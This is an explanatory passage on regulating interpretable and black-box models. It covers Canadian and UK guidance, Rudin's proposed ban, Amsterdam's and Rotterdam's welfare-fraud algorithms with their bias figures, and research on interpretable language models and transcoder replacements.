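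Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also leaves the choice to the institution. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks and insurers. The explanation a model needs can depend on its purpose, how independently it operates, its effect on customers and the relevant law. Model reviewers have to judge whether the explanation is good enough for the intended use. For a "black box approach", the institution should consider whether it needs other controls. It can approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them or can justify using the model anyway.

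OSFI's definition of a model is broader than the one in SR 26-2 because it includes methods that apply "judgmental assumptions". A rule list written by experts could therefore count as a model in Canada even if a US bank could leave it out. The institution would identify the list as a model, assess its risk, and could exempt it from most of the requirements if the risk were negligible. This seems better than deciding at the start that a method is too simple to be a model, because somebody has to consider what could go wrong.

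### When the UK regulator prefers a readable model

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, states the strongest official preference for readable models. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, it advises organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes when the data describe people's demographic characteristics, behaviour or social circumstances, because of the risk of bias and discrimination. It says more complex models may be suitable for biological or physical data, such as data used to predict a protein's structure.

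The invented lender should start with a readable model because its data include age, missed payments and time at the current address. The ICO gives the same advice for unusual data about people, such as readings from a phone's motion sensor. If a credit model uses GPS locations, the developer should record what those locations are supposed to indicate about the borrower.

An organisation can still use a black box if it has considered the risks, has the staff and resources to manage the model responsibly, and can explain it well enough for its purpose. It should also record why it chose the model. These conditions are guidance on complying with data protection law, and the lender could try to justify its GBM under them.

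The ICO is also cautious about black boxes that support an interpretable model. It found that some banks and insurers used black boxes to choose or combine inputs, while keeping interpretable models for decisions about customers. If a bank creates a new input this way, it should explain what the input represents. If it shows the black box's results to the people who make decisions, it should hold the black box to the same standards as the main model, because a loan officer might otherwise follow a model that nobody had reviewed.

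To help organisations choose, the ICO lists 11 "broadly interpretable" techniques and four "broadly 'black box'" ones. An EBM belongs in both groups because it is a GAM, which the ICO considers interpretable, but its curves come from an ensemble of trees, and the ICO lists ensembles as black boxes. K-nearest neighbours is on the interpretable list because a person can see which past cases determined a prediction. But to understand the whole model, a regulator would need to study all the past cases and how the program measures the distance between them. The ICO acknowledges that the readability of trees and regressions depends on the number of inputs. A regulator that turned this list into a binding rule would need to judge the finished model as well as the technique.

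### A ban with one exception

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for a US Senate forum, Rudin proposes a stricter rule. People could use a black box for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects someone's life only if no equally accurate interpretable model could be constructed for the task. The rule would cover tabular data with uncertain outcomes. At a minimum, it would apply to bail and parole, loans that determine whether someone can buy a home, and many healthcare decisions. She would exempt models that are always right and results that people can easily check.

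She argues mainly that if a readable model predicts as accurately as a black box, society gains nothing from the black box and loses the ability to find its mistakes. She adds that doctors who understand a model can take responsibility for their patients instead of having to trust the model. Her example is the seizure score 2HELPS2B, which she considers as accurate as any black box anyone could build from the same data. Nobody can test every possible black box, so the evidence can't fully support that claim.

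Rudin also describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, concerns emerged about the software's accuracy, and the office eventually stopped using it. This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to important software, but the problem was secrecy, and access could have raised the same concerns even if the method had been too complex to read.

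### Who would prove that two models are equally accurate?

The rule's main practical weakness is its exception. A lender can't prove that no equally accurate readable model exists, since someone might later invent one. Requiring that proof would in effect ban all unreadable models. If the regulator instead had to build the readable model, an agency with few statisticians would rarely enforce the rule.

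A proof from GOSDT that a tree is optimal wouldn't settle the question, because it doesn't cover EBMs, trees that use better inputs, or performance on new applicants. A contest would be more practical. The regulator would keep some of the lender's past loans secret, give an independent team the rest and a few months to build a readable model, and test that model and the lender's on the secret loans. Rudin notes that the US standards institute NIST already tests facial recognition programs that anyone can submit, and she wants it to test other algorithms. NIST could run these contests too.

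Someone would still have to define "equally accurate". Suppose the lender's GBM is wrong on 12% of applicants, the best readable model is wrong on 12.2%, and the two disagree on 4%. A test on 10,000 loans couldn't show that the GBM was better, because the margin of error would be about twice the difference. A test on a million loans could, because the margin would be only about 0.04 percentage points. A small lender might therefore have to give up a GBM that a large one could keep, even though each model had the same error rate at both lenders. The regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum gain in advance, such as half a percentage point, and requiring evidence that the GBM achieves it.

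If Rudin's rule included a minimum gain, it would resemble the EBA's advice to avoid complexity that brings no significant improvement. But Rudin's rule would be binding, and it would cover decisions about people's lives instead of a bank's capital.

### Would people lose accurate predictions?

The rule already allows for cases where a readable model predicts less accurately, because the lender could keep a GBM that was truly better. The lender could also train a GBM to look for patterns and then add those patterns to a readable model.

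More seriously, equal average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for a small group, such as patients with a rare disease, and the regulator may have too few cases to detect the difference.

The proposal could also be too lenient. If the lender's GBM beat every readable model by one percentage point, the lender could keep it, along with its unlawful rule about part-time workers. A regulator could use the proposal to identify unnecessary black boxes, but it includes no method for making the remaining ones safe.

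### Trade secrets and gaming

A company that sells a readable model may find it hard to stop customers from copying it. Anyone who has seen the 2HELPS2B score can write down its points, while the developer may have spent years collecting and cleaning the data. In her 2018 paper, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. That could work for hospitals and courts, which can share a model without losing business. It would suit lenders less, because they compete by predicting default better than their rivals.

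However, a rule requiring readable models doesn't have to make them public, because the lender could give its model to the regulator in confidence. The lender also can't rely on complexity to protect a black box, because a competitor who can submit enough applications to the model may be able to train a copy.

Confidentiality also reduces the risk of gaming, in which people change their answers to get a better result without changing their real risk. Suppose a rule list refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000. An applicant who earns £29,500 and knows the rule might slightly overstate their income. Applicants could easily work out which answers to change because there are only three inputs.

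Rudin replies in the same paper that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, and that people who improve their credit scores should become better borrowers. This is convincing for an input such as existing debts, since an applicant who repays them is less likely to default. It is less convincing for income that the lender doesn't verify, or for fraud detection, where criminals would study the published rules to evade them. A lender could verify the inputs people are most tempted to misstate, and tell each refused applicant why she was refused without publishing the whole model.

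## What happened when Amsterdam chose a readable model?

The ICO advises organisations to prefer readable models when the data describe people's behaviour or social circumstances. Amsterdam chose a readable model for Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Smart Check was an EBM with only 15 inputs, and the city showed it to outsiders who asked. In a live pilot in 2023, it flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, was hardly better at identifying those who needed investigating, and wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city dropped it that November.

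The fullest technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by investigative journalists who spent eight months testing the model. The Pulitzer Center published the story they wrote with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### A model with 15 inputs

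When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Amsterdam wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's initial check, so that fewer people would be investigated and more of the investigations would be justified. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year.

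Smart Check's inputs included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They removed age after the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. Smart Check gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and the city referred anyone who scored above 0.56.

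The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the labels recorded whether staff had found a case "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted this was partly a matter of interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same. Second, more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although staff normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

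### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. These are the results for the city's first model:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged / all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged / all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
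| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A model satisfies "statistical parity" if it flags the same share of every group. On this measure and the two false positive measures, Smart Check was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so a reviewer who looked only at the false discovery rate would have concluded that the model was harsher on Dutch applicants.

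The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. However, equalising this share would still have left blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones did need investigation, so a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was blameless. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

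### The first test and the pilot

In May 2022, the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

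To correct the model's bias on nationality, the team changed how much each training case counted. Suppose caseworkers had marked 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases and 450 of 1,000 Western ones as worth investigating. If each marked non-Western case counts as 0.875 of a case and each marked Western one as 1.17, both groups have the equivalent of 525 marked cases. Opposite adjustments to the unmarked cases keep each group's total at 1,000. The program is then less likely to give high scores for characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants.

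This worked on the city's chosen measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between the two groups' false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to flag parents wrongly, and that gap grew too.

The sources disagree about when the live pilot took place. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, with an end date of September. The entry describes the pilot in the present tense and its evaluation as still to come, so its dates may be planned rather than actual. Pulitzer Center reports a planned start in March.

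Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications. The number of investigations rose, although the city had hoped it would fall, and the investigations were about as likely to be justified as before. The bias also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low, and the training data could explain why. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications did, and the cases were otherwise alike, the model would overestimate every applicant's log-odds by about 2.6. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold or lowering the EBM's baseline.

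The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men, the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3. If wrongful flags were more common, chance would be a less likely explanation for a 22% gap. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city lost its best benchmark. But Pulitzer Center says a human was to review the same applications. According to the register, an employee checked each flag after the model raised it, which isn't an independent comparison.

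In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. A few months later, he said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot if it showed that the algorithm contained "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to the fall of 2024, but also places it less than a year after reporting began in 2023, so 2024 is probably a mistake. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot had positive results on its chosen measures and ended because of the council's concerns. That account is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation or with the results the city gave the journalists. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claims that Smart Check selects cases better than staff do and treats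 most groups more equally.

### What outsiders could learn from the model

When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city supplied them at once, along with several versions of the model. The journalists could invent an applicant and see how Smart Check would score her. Anyone with the files could confirm that no curve used gender or nationality, and check whether having more assets raised or lowered the score.

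But the journalists couldn't have found the bias by reading the curves. The reweighted model looked fair on nationality in the first set of applications and unfair in the next, though its curves were the same both times. Counting wrongful flags by group requires each applicant's score and group, and whether an investigation was justified. The designers had also left nationality out of the model, so a reader couldn't see nationality's effects.

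EU data protection law barred the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The tests covered eight ways of dividing applicants (by gender, citizenship, age and parenthood), three sets of data, and the model before and after reweighting. They revealed the bias against parents, and the city acknowledged that its own analysis had not looked at parenthood.

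The journalists had to trust the city, which could have supplied false numbers, although they saw no sign that it had. City staff also couldn't recreate their original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions held. Separate totals for women and for non-Western applicants also don't show how the model treats non-Western women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that reweighting could leave bias affecting such combinations of groups. A regulator with access to the records could check these combinations, if each contained enough people.

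### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a much less readable model to decide which existing welfare recipients to investigate. The model was a gradient boosting machine with 315 variables and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. The inputs included language skills and caseworkers' impressions. WIRED reported one caseworker's note that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" didn't suit a job application.

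Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to obtain what it needed to examine the system. Rotterdam eventually released the code and trained model but refused to release the training data, which it then disclosed by accident in the source code of charts it had sent. Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, counts six years from the model's introduction until the public had a full picture of it.

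The journalists ran two kinds of test on each variable. In the first, they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. In the second, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This isolated the effect of gender because everything else stayed the same. They counted anyone above the cut-off for the top 10% of scores as high risk.

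In the second test, changing everyone from a man to a woman made a high-risk rating 1.25 times as likely. Changing everyone's Dutch from strong to poor made it 2.2 times as likely. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child made a high-risk rating only 1.09 times as likely. Most of the overrepresentation therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

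The journalists could make these discoveries despite the model's complexity because they could run it as often as they liked. But the complexity limited what they could rule out, since 315 variables form 49,455 possible pairs and the journalists couldn't test every combination. They built profiles from characteristics that had already raised scores separately, and found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man. This search could have missed a rule like the invented lender's, which penalises two facts only when they occur together, if neither fact noticeably raised scores on its own. An EBM would need a separate heatmap for each such pair.

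Rotterdam also withheld the outcomes for the people in the training data, so the journalists could show that women scored higher than men, but not whether the model was wrong more often about women. In Amsterdam, they had error rates by group but no individual records.

Other faults had nothing to do with the type of model. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have contained about 880, yet age was by far the most important input. An EBM would have learned from the same 52 people, although a graph showing the number of cases under the age curve would have made the gap obvious. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that scrutiny of the model's categories could have identified its biases before the city used it. A reviewer needs the list of inputs and some knowledge of the welfare system to do this,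 but doesn't need a readable model.

Lighthouse Reports attributes Amsterdam's openness to the city's earlier work on fairness and transparency. Readability does not explain why Amsterdam answered at once and the other city took so long, because a city equally confident in a GBM could have released it just as quickly.

The benefit of readability is clearer for the people under investigation. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a Dutch advisory committee judged Rotterdam's method too complex to explain to them. The city could only tell a recipient how many trees had selected her because of her age and how many because of her housing. With a simpler model, it could tell her that she was selected for her age range and type of housing, and she could dispute either point. The committee recommended simpler methods, such as logistic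 regression, but warned that simple profiles can also discriminate by proxy. It also advised cities to keep investigating some people at random, which would give them an unbiased sample for checking any model.

### Was the task the problem?

De Zwart thought that no technical adjustment could fix Smart Check. He questioned whether a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. In March 2022, the Participation Council had called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

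Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 970. It flags 121 applications, of which 97 are not fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so more of its flags could have been justified. But when an offence is rare, wrongly flagging people is hard to avoid with any kind of model.

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) identify five types of hazard in a black-box model that a major Dutch city had used to detect welfare fraud. They find that several major hazards would have remained with an interpretable model. El Aazani and colleagues focus more on what happens after the model selects someone. They would allow a city to use more variables if it contacted people to help them correct mistakes, and fewer if it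 treated them as suspects.

Selection remained biased after Amsterdam stopped the pilot, because the city went back to using caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Their argument is strong against anyone who assumes the old process was fair, but not against the Participation Council, which had always considered that process discriminatory too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

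## Can either approach work for language models and image models?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to age because it was a named input. A model that takes photographs or letters as input has no comparable list of named inputs. A colour photo of a car at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. If the camera moves slightly, most of those numbers change although the photo still shows the same car, so a rule about a single pixel would be meaningless. Words have meanings, but their meanings depend on the words around them. A rule that treats "refused" as a bad sign would wrongly flag "no bank has ever refused me".

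No short rule list performs nearly as well as a large neural network on text or images. Rudin distinguishes tabular data from "raw" data such as images and speech, and accepts that raw data benefit from very complex models. Nobody can be sure whether a borrower will default, and this noise narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models of loans. Image classification has little such noise, because a photo either contains a chair or doesn't, and Rudin expects a classifier to get this right more than 99% of the time.

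Researchers who want readable models for raw data therefore use a neural network and try to make part of it readable. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, which combine numbers using weights learned in training.

### Prototype networks

Rudin's example of an interpretable image model is ProtoPNet, which she shows identifying a bird. It compares parts of the photo with parts of typical images of each species and gives each comparison a score. It then picks the species with the highest total score.

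If such a model had ten prototypes for each of 200 species, a reviewer could look at all 2,000. She might find one that shows a twig instead of a bird, which would suggest that the model relies partly on the background. The model's last step is as readable as a points score, but she couldn't read how the network calculates similarity. Two image parts might get a high score because of their shape, their colour or the lighting.

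Rudin says interpretable neural networks are as accurate as black boxes in computer vision, and suggests using them for medical imaging, self-driving cars and face recognition. Her statement gives no accuracy figures for ProtoPNet, and she acknowledges that such networks are much less popular than black boxes. ProtoPNet chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it couldn't replace a model that answers open questions about a photo.

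### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses them to reach its answer. Suppose an insurer uses one to estimate repair costs from photos of damaged cars. A neural network predicts concepts such as whether the bumper is cracked and whether the airbag has opened. A second, simpler part adds an amount to the estimate for each problem found. If the network wrongly detects an open airbag, an assessor can correct that entry and recalculate the cost by hand.

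The developer needs labels for every concept, and the list may be incomplete. If the list omits flood damage, the second part can't take flooding into account. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Some researchers therefore add concepts that carry the missing information but have no labels or names.

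The largest example seems to be Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Just before the output, the model represents its internal state as a sum of three parts:

- up to 32 named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000
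- up to 128 unlabelled concepts, from about 100,000
- a residual, which contains whatever the concepts miss

Each part adds to or subtracts from the score of every token the model might write. Suppose the invented lender used such a model to write its decisions, and the word "refuse" had a score of 4.0. Named concepts might contribute 2.1 of that, unlabelled concepts 1.4, and the residual 0.5. If the named concept "irregular income" contributed 1.3 of the 2.1, and the reviewer deleted it from the sum, the score would fall by exactly 1.3.

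She still couldn't tell how the earlier layers had classified the applicant's income as irregular. The concept might also contain more information than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A lender's reviewer would worry that the irregular-income concept might carry information about ethnicity in the same way.

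Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six older open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance. When the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, they found that the layer reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Removing the residual forced everything through the concepts, but capability fell so much that the researchers kept it.

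The concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share from concepts a person could name may be much lower. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to build a language model whose inner workings people could understand. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and nearly all of their weights are nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

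They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while the rest of the model stayed fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text.

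Another circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. It closed a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers expected a long list to dilute the signal. When they tested long lists, the model did start to close nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A reviewer who relied on tests alone might never have thought to vary the length of the list.

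Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They suggest that a more realistic goal is the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

Large models also take people a long time to interpret. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. At one minute per weight, a person would need 19 years without a break to read 10 million weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But the study used small models, and explaining individual weights does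 not yet explain what the whole model does.

### Replacement models

A short decision tree can't imitate a language model, so researchers build surrogates by replacing some of the model's layers with more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate built this way at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The researchers kept the attention layers and trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs.

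The transcoder has up to 30 million units called features, but only around a hundred are active at each token. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated other features that made the words' first letters more likely in the output, which led to "DAG".

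To measure fidelity, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model on varied prompts and checked whether its most likely next token matched the original's. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement matched on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text might be higher.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the replacement's errors back and copy the original's attention patterns. The output then matches exactly, but it would match even with a poor transcoder, so this is not evidence of fidelity. A better check is to strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the original model responds as the replacement predicts. The results generally agreed. The method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such models, now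 offers replacements from the group OpenMOSS that also cover attention, for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

The figures from 2026 are hard to compare with Anthropic's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on a small set of prompts for particular tasks. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different measure on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has about 8 billion weights. They traced how the input influenced the predicted token in 100 prompts. On average, 90% of the influence at each step came from readable parts instead of error terms, but only 62% followed a path that was readable all the way from input to output. The second figure is lower because losses compound across steps. If each step loses a tenth, about 59% is left after five steps.

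These percentages measure influence, so they don't show how often the two models would write the same token. Among the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the worst at reproducing the MLPs' outputs still had the second-highest share of fully readable paths. The researchers attribute this to its larger number of active features. A developer could therefore raise the percentages by making each explanation longer.

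*DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders to replace all the MLPs in versions of the image generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In one version of FLUX.1, on the part that processes the image, the transcoders' normalised error was 0.04 to 0.23, where 0 is perfect.

### What a match rate would mean to a regulator

Suppose the lender's language model writes letters to applicants, and a replacement matches 50% of its tokens. If matches were independent, the two models would write the same 20-token sentence about once in a million attempts. If 98.7% of tokens matched, still independently, they would write the same 100-token letter 27% of the time. Some differences wouldn't matter, such as "big" in place of "large". But adding or dropping a single "not" can reverse a decision, and each changed token can affect the ones after it. A regulator can't conclude from either match rate that a fault missing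 from the replacement is also missing from the original.

Even a perfect match between two models' outputs wouldn't show that they reach their answers in the same way. In *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a small artificial model whose workings they knew. The transcoders could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but hid the steps the model actually used. Training commonly penalizes transcoders for using too many features, and this penalty can encourage the problem. They also found preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

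This could hide what a lender's reviewer is looking for. Suppose the original model infers from a job description that an applicant works part-time, and raises her estimated risk because of it. The replacement might show the job description raising the risk directly. The reviewer would then see that occupation affects risk, but not that the model penalized the applicant for working part-time, which the law forbids.

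Another replacement might also give a different explanation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 of them, or 2%, had a close match in the other transcoder. About half of these corresponded to single units in the original model. The researchers also compared how one layer and its transcoder responded to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same response.

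The study mainly covered transcoders that replace one layer at a time, so its figures may not apply to Anthropic's transcoders. The figures are still a reason for a regulator to ask for at least two separately trained replacements and give more weight to features the replacements share.

These surrogates are also too large for anyone to read in full. Even after researchers remove the less important parts, the diagram for a single prompt often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. In practice, a replacement model gives local explanations, which can suggest faults to test for in the original model.

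A surrogate for one narrow behaviour may be more realistic. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. They changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. The researchers suggest using this approach for important behaviours such as deception or refusal, but their results are preliminary.

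### Using a large model to build a small one

A developer can also use a language model to help build a readable model, and then deploy only the readable one. The lender could describe its 30 variables to a language model and ask for new inputs or candidate rules. One new input might be debt repayments as a share of income after rent. The lender could then run CORELS on past loans to choose the best rules, and the reviewer could check the finished list as she would any other.

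She shouldn't treat the language model's reasons as evidence, because it can produce a plausible reason for almost any rule. The lender should also measure accuracy on its own recent loans, because the language model's training data might already include the answers for a well-known public dataset.

A small interpretable model is less useful if it needs a large model to supply its inputs. Suppose applicants can send a letter explaining their missed payments. A language model turns each letter into six yes-or-no answers, such as whether the applicant lost a job, and a points score adds them up. The reviewer can see how the score is calculated but not how the language model arrived at the answers. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 26% of letters will produce at least one wrong answer.

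This is a concept bottleneck in two separate pieces, which lets staff compare the six answers with the letter. To find out whether those answers leave out anything useful, the lender can test whether a model that reads the whole letter predicts default more accurately. If it doesn't, the lender could put the six questions on its application form and stop using the language model. Doctors supply the items for the seizure score 2HELPS2B in much the same way.

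### When nobody can read the model

If none of these methods is good enough, reviewers have to rely on controls around the model. US bank regulators have left generative AI out of their new model guidance, but supervisors elsewhere have suggested several controls.

The simplest option is to limit what the model does. The lender could let a language model summarise letters but not estimate the risk of default. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the international insurance supervisors say in their paper that an AI system should fail safely or pass the case to a person if, in unexpected conditions, it can't provide enough confidence. For example, a letter in a language the lender hasn't tested the model on should go straight to staff.

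Behavioural tests can show whether the model treats similar people differently. The reviewer could take 1,000 letters, change only the applicant's name, and compare the summaries. But tests cover a much smaller share of the possible inputs than they do with tabular data. If a letter contains ten facts and there are five ways to phrase each one, an applicant could write the letter in almost 10 million ways. The reviewer also learns little from a random sample of real letters about how the model handles letters that people write to manipulate it.

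Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to include. Madsen and colleagues regularly ran five general benchmarks while training Steerling-8B, but none of them tested maths or coding, so they discovered only at the end of the main training run that the model was poor at both.

Monitoring can catch problems that appear after approval. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, expects monitoring to show whether changes in a model's environment have affected the model's performance or reliability. The lender could have staff answer the six questions for 200 random letters a week and compare their answers with the model's. If the model's error rate on one question rose from 5% to 10%, the weekly count would rise from about 10 errors to about 20, which would rarely happen by chance. The lender should also repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes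 the model.

Finally, a reviewer can examine the process: where the training data came from, which tests the model failed, who approved it and who can switch it off. Much of this information may belong to a supplier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that regulators may not be able to assess an AI system's explainability properly without a full view of the companies and components behind it. Even good records can't prove that a model behaves well, so the reviewer would still have to test it.
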